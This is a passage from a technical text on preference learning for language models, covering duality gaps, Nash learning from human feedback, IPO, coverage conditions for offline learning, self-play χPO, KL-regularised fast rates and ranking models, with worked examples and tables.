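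The duality gap measures how far a policy is from winning:

DG(π̂) = max over π of ℓ(π, π̂) − min over π of ℓ(π̂, π).

Swapping the players changes the sign of ℓ, so the two terms contribute equally and the gap is twice the best opponent's margin. The gap is 2/3 for the policy that always gives A and 0 for the uniform policy.

### A fixed opponent or an adaptive one

Munos and others (2023) add the KL penalty to this game in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) writes the resulting objective as

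P(π₁ beats π₂) − β·KL(π₁‖π_ref) + β·KL(π₂‖π_ref),

which the first player maximises and the second minimises. The penalties make the objective strictly concave for one player and strictly convex for the other, so there is exactly one equilibrium. The unregularised game can have several.

Against a fixed opponent, each player faces the usual regularised problem with its win rate as the reward. At equilibrium, both players therefore use the policy that satisfies

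π*(y) = π_ref(y)·e^(P(y beats π*)/β) / Z.

The policy appears on both sides, so this formula does not give π* directly.

IPO, the squared-loss method introduced earlier, keeps the opponent fixed. Azar and others (2024) designed it to maximise the win rate against the policy that generated the data, minus a KL penalty. It doesn't assume that a reward exists or that preferences are free of cycles. If people compare independent samples from the data policy, the least-squares fit averages each response's results over its opponents. The solution then has the same formula, except that the data policy replaces π* in the exponent. This holds even when no policy can match every pair's target.

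IPO does assume that the policy class contains this solution, that π_ref can give the same responses as the data policy, and that there are enough comparisons to estimate the win rates. (With a penalty weight of τ, its loss is (z − 1/(2τ))², where z is the difference in log ratios, so β in the earlier form of the loss equals 2τ.)

The table applies these methods to the cycle, with unlimited data and π_ref = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25).

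| Policy | A | B | C | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π_ref | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.167 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.296 |
| IPO, penalty weight 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.214 |
| Regularised game, β = 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.126 |
| Regularised game, β = 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.011 |
| Minimax winner | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

IPO's policy beats π_ref, as intended, but has a larger duality gap because its objective doesn't account for policies that would beat it. As the penalty shrinks, IPO's policy approaches always giving C, which loses to B, whereas the solution of the regularised game approaches the minimax winner.

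The game also differs from reward maximisation when a reward exists. Suppose there are only two responses, with rewards that differ by 5. The better response then wins 99.3% of comparisons, but its advantage in the exponent is 0.493 instead of 5. A reward difference of 10 raises this advantage only to 0.49995. The penalty therefore has much more influence at the same β. Ye and colleagues note that using the log-odds of winning as the payoff would split the game into two ordinary reward problems.

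The use of win rates has one statistical benefit. The theorems below never convert probabilities into rewards, so they have no factor of e^(R_max).

### Pessimism about preferences

Ye and colleagues give an offline algorithm for the regularised game. It first fits a preference model P̂ by maximum likelihood. It then keeps every model P in the class 𝒫 whose squared differences from P̂ sum to at most log(|𝒫|/δ) over the n comparisons. Finally, it chooses the policy with the highest worst-case regularised score over all opponents and remaining models.

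If 𝒫 is finite and contains the true preference model, then with probability at least 1 − δ the trained policy's worst-case score falls short of the equilibrium's by at most

4·√(2·C·log(|𝒫|/δ)/n).

The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio of two errors in P̂ over all opponents and all models in 𝒫. The numerator is the squared average error when the equilibrium policy plays the opponent, and the denominator is the average squared error on the data. With 1,000 models, δ = 5% and C = 10, about 317,000 comparisons are enough to guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1.

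C could easily be far larger for language models. Ye and colleagues measured an average KL divergence of 456 between the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model that generated their data and the 2-billion-parameter model they wanted to train. A policy that far from the data would have a ratio-based coverage coefficient of at least e^456, or about 10^198. They conclude that learning the optimal policy from fixed data is unlikely to work, so they collect preferences during training instead.

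The algorithm is also impractical to run. Scoring a single policy requires searching over opponents and over preference models in the confidence set. Nobody has an efficient exact method for solving this nested problem with neural networks.

### Why covering the winner is not enough

When a reward explains the preferences, χPO needs the data to cover only the comparison policy. Huang and colleagues prove that this coverage is not enough for any method under general preferences. Their Theorem 7.1 uses one prompt, four responses (A, B, C and D) and two possible preference models. A, B and C tie with one another under both models, which differ only in how these three responses compare with D.

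| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A against D | Tie | A always loses |
| B against D | B always loses | Tie |
| C against D | C always wins | C always loses |

Always giving A is a minimax winner under model 1, and always giving B is one under model 2. If π_ref gives A and B half the time each, both winners have a coverage coefficient of 2. But π_ref never gives D, so under either model each response in a comparison wins with probability 1/2, and we cannot tell which model is true however much data we collect.

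The learner knows that one of these two models is correct but still cannot choose safely. Always giving A has a duality gap of 0 under model 1, but a gap of 2, the largest possible, under model 2. Always giving B swaps these two gaps. By the theorem, for every algorithm and every n, the expected duality gap is at least 1/8 under one of the models.

For this example, the true limit is higher. If π(A) is the probability of A, and so on, the gaps are

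- model 1: 2·max(0, π(B) − π(C), π(D)),
- model 2: 2·(π(A) + π(C)).

The larger of the two is smallest for the policy that gives B half the time and C and D a quarter of the time each, where both equal 1/2. Randomising between policies does not help, because both gaps are convex. (The published proof splits policies into two cases that leave some out, but changing a threshold from 1/2 to 1/4 closes the hole.)

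This situation cannot arise when a reward explains the preferences. If A, B and C tie, they have equal rewards and all fare the same against D. A learner can then match A by choosing any of the three, without any information about D. A guarantee relative to A holds even if D is better.

A minimax winner, by contrast, must at least tie with every opponent. Ties between A and B do not show how either fares against D, so a learner can have plenty of data on the winning response without being able to tell that it wins. Cui and Du (2022) found the same obstacle in general two-player games and showed that the data must cover the equilibrium policy paired with every policy an opponent might switch to, a condition called unilateral coverage. Huang and colleagues needed a new example because the earlier examples lacked the symmetry of preferences.

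### Self-play with a chi-squared penalty

Huang and colleagues also give an iterative version of χPO for the unregularised game. It fits a preference function ℓ̂ to the comparisons by least squares, then improves a policy by playing it against itself:

1. Start with π_ref.
2. For each prompt, sample a response b from the current policy, and use ℓ̂(x, a, b) as the reward of any other response a.
3. Move to a policy that scores well on this reward, with penalties for leaving π_ref and for leaving the current policy.
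4. Repeat for T rounds, and return an equal mixture of the T policies.

The penalty for leaving π_ref is the mixed penalty from χPO. The penalty for leaving the current policy keeps each step small. Without it, the learner could go round the cycle indefinitely, from A to C to B and back to A. Each step is an ordinary regression on m pairs of responses from π_ref, and these pairs need no human judgements.

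The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The class ℒ of preference functions contains the true one.
- The policy class contains the exact solution of every update, starting from any policy in the class and using any function in ℒ.
- The quantity (1 + T)·Δ − T·Δ′ is at most V_max in absolute value, where Δ and Δ′ are the differences in implicit reward that any two policies in the class assign to the same pair of responses.

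With suitable settings for β, T and the step size, the duality gap is, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to constants, at most

subopt(C) + C·( V_max·log(|Π|/δ)/√m + log(|Π||ℒ|/δ)/√n )

for every C ≥ 1. Here subopt(C) is how much better the strongest opponent does against π̂ than the strongest opponent within a chi-squared divergence C of π_ref on every prompt. The guarantee is therefore useful if some well-covered opponent exposes the trained policy's weaknesses nearly as well as the best opponent does.

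In the cycle, every opponent has a chi-squared divergence of at most 1.5 from π_ref, so subopt(1.5) is zero. In the four-response example, a policy that always gives A loses every comparison with D under model 2. No opponent with a finite divergence from π_ref can give D, so subopt(C) is 1 for every C, and the bound correctly gives no guarantee.

If every policy in the class is within a divergence C, the labelled-data term implies a sample size of order C²/ε². (The paper's discussion gives C/ε², which does not follow from its bound.) Huang and colleagues show that this requirement is never stronger than unilateral coverage, which multiplies the ratios for the two players.

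The third assumption becomes more demanding as T grows, because T multiplies the difference between the two policies' implicit rewards. If one policy is π_ref and the other has an implicit reward difference of 0.5, then T = 1,000 requires V_max to be at least 500. V_max affects only the term with m, so a developer can compensate for a large V_max with more unlabelled pairs, but the paper's formula for T then requires about 500 million of them for 2,000 human comparisons.

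### Faster rates from the KL penalty

The bounds of Ye and Huang shrink like 1/√n. As in the reward setting, a faster rate is possible when policies are scored with the KL penalty included. Some of the new results are for learners that collect their own data, so they do not apply to a fixed dataset. For example, in *Achieving Logarithmic Regret in KL-Regularized Zero-Sum Markov Games*, Nayak, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that the total shortfall of their algorithms over T rounds grows only logarithmically in T.

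Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, do prove a fast rate for fixed data. Their method fits the payoffs by least squares and returns the equilibrium of the fitted regularised game, without any pessimism. If the class 𝒢 of payoff functions is finite and contains the true one, the regularised duality gap is of order

(1/β + 1/β³)·C_uni·log(|𝒢|/δ)/n,

where C_uni measures unilateral coverage.

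The argument for rewards also applies against a fixed opponent, so an error e in the payoffs increases the policy's suboptimality by only about e²/β. But the learner's opponent comes from the fitted game, so it is slightly wrong too. Zhang and colleagues show that the fitted equilibrium differs from the true one by at most 2E/β in total probability, where E is the largest payoff error of any response against the true equilibrium policy. When both players deviate, the errors cancel because one player's gain is the other's loss. The data therefore don't have to cover the trained policy paired with itself.

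The factor 1/β³ makes the result much weaker when the penalty is small. At β = 0.1, the factor in brackets is 1,010. If the coverage coefficients are similar and constants are ignored, the fast bound is then tighter than the slow one only when n exceeds about a million times C·log(|𝒢|/δ). At β = 1, n needs to exceed only 4 times C·log(|𝒢|/δ).

Zhang and colleagues also analyse self-play on the fitted payoffs, which avoids computing the equilibrium exactly but adds an error of order 1/(β√T) after T rounds. A follow-up, *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*, extends the pessimism-free approach to games with many steps.

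Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, had already claimed a 1/ε sample size for general preferences and fixed data. They use the fitted equilibrium directly and require only single-policy coverage. Their result does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the two results measure different gaps. In the regularised game, neither player can give a response that π_ref never gives.

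In the four-response example, this removes D from the game. All remaining responses tie, so π_ref is the regularised equilibrium under both models. A learner that returns π_ref therefore has a regularised gap of 0, but its unregularised duality gap is 1 under both models. The KL penalty changes the objective so that the unseen opponent no longer counts, which does not solve the original problem.

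### Rankings of several responses

People can also rank K responses at once, as they did for InstructGPT. Zhu and colleagues analyse two estimators for such data under the Plackett–Luce model. One maximises the likelihood of the full ranking, and the other splits the ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and treats them as separate comparisons. Both converge to the true reward, but the first is more efficient with large samples.

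The pairs from one ranking are not independent, so they contain less information than the same number of separate comparisons. For three equally good responses, the estimators' large-sample variances show that one ranking is worth about 2.33 independent comparisons with the full likelihood and 2.25 with the split version, instead of 3, so the split version loses little compared with the full likelihood in this case.

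Plackett–Luce, the model for rankings, still assumes a reward, because it implies Bradley–Terry for every pair. But rankings can show where a cycle comes from. In the three-group example, each response comes first in a third of the rankings, so Plackett–Luce gives all three equal rewards and predicts all six possible orders equally often. Only three appear in the data, which suggests distinct groups of raters. This clue is missing from a dataset of separate comparisons, although the cycle still appears there.

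### Preferences that reveal the target model

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) keeps the Bradley–Terry form but changes what the learner is trying to find. It assumes that there is an ideal language model π* and that people's choices depend on its probabilities:

P(a beats b | x) = π*(a|x)^γ / (π*(a|x)^γ + π*(b|x)^γ).

This is a Bradley–Terry model with reward γ log π*, so it still excludes cycles. The aim is to recover π* itself, which here does not depend on a reference policy or a penalty. The paper argues that researchers usually prove that RLHF converges to the optimum of its objective without explaining why that optimum is desirable.

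Its simplest method chooses the policy that makes the recorded choices most likely. This is DPO with β = γ and a reference policy that gives every response equal weight. The theorem assumes that a finite policy class Π contains π* and that log-probabilities, after subtracting their average for each prompt, are bounded. It also needs a coverage constant C_Π such that, for every policy in the class, the average squared reward error under π* is at most C_Π times that under the data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

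KL(π*‖π̂) ≲ C_Π·log(|Π|/δ)/(γ²n).

The rate is 1/n because the KL divergence is quadratic in the reward error near π*. The paper proves the same rate for two methods that first fit a reward model. One trains the policy to reproduce the reward model's predicted preferences, and the other is RLHF with an added entropy term. The proofs set the weight of the KL penalty to zero.

The hidden constant depends on the bound on log-probabilities, which can be very large for long responses. The theorem also assumes that γ is known, although the comparisons determine only the product γ log π*. If three responses have Bradley–Terry rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the target is (0.090, 0.245, 0.665) at γ = 1 and (0.016, 0.117, 0.867) at γ = 0.5. Both fit the data equally well, so the choice of γ determines how concentrated the "ideal" model is, much as the choice of β does in RLHF.

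Under this assumption, an answer's quality also depends on its exact wording. Suppose the ideal model answers "yes" half the time and divides the other half equally among 500 longer phrasings of the same answer. At γ = 1, people would have to prefer "yes" to any particular longer phrasing 99.8% of the time. At γ = 0.1, they would still have to prefer it 65% of the time, even if they consider all the answers equally good.
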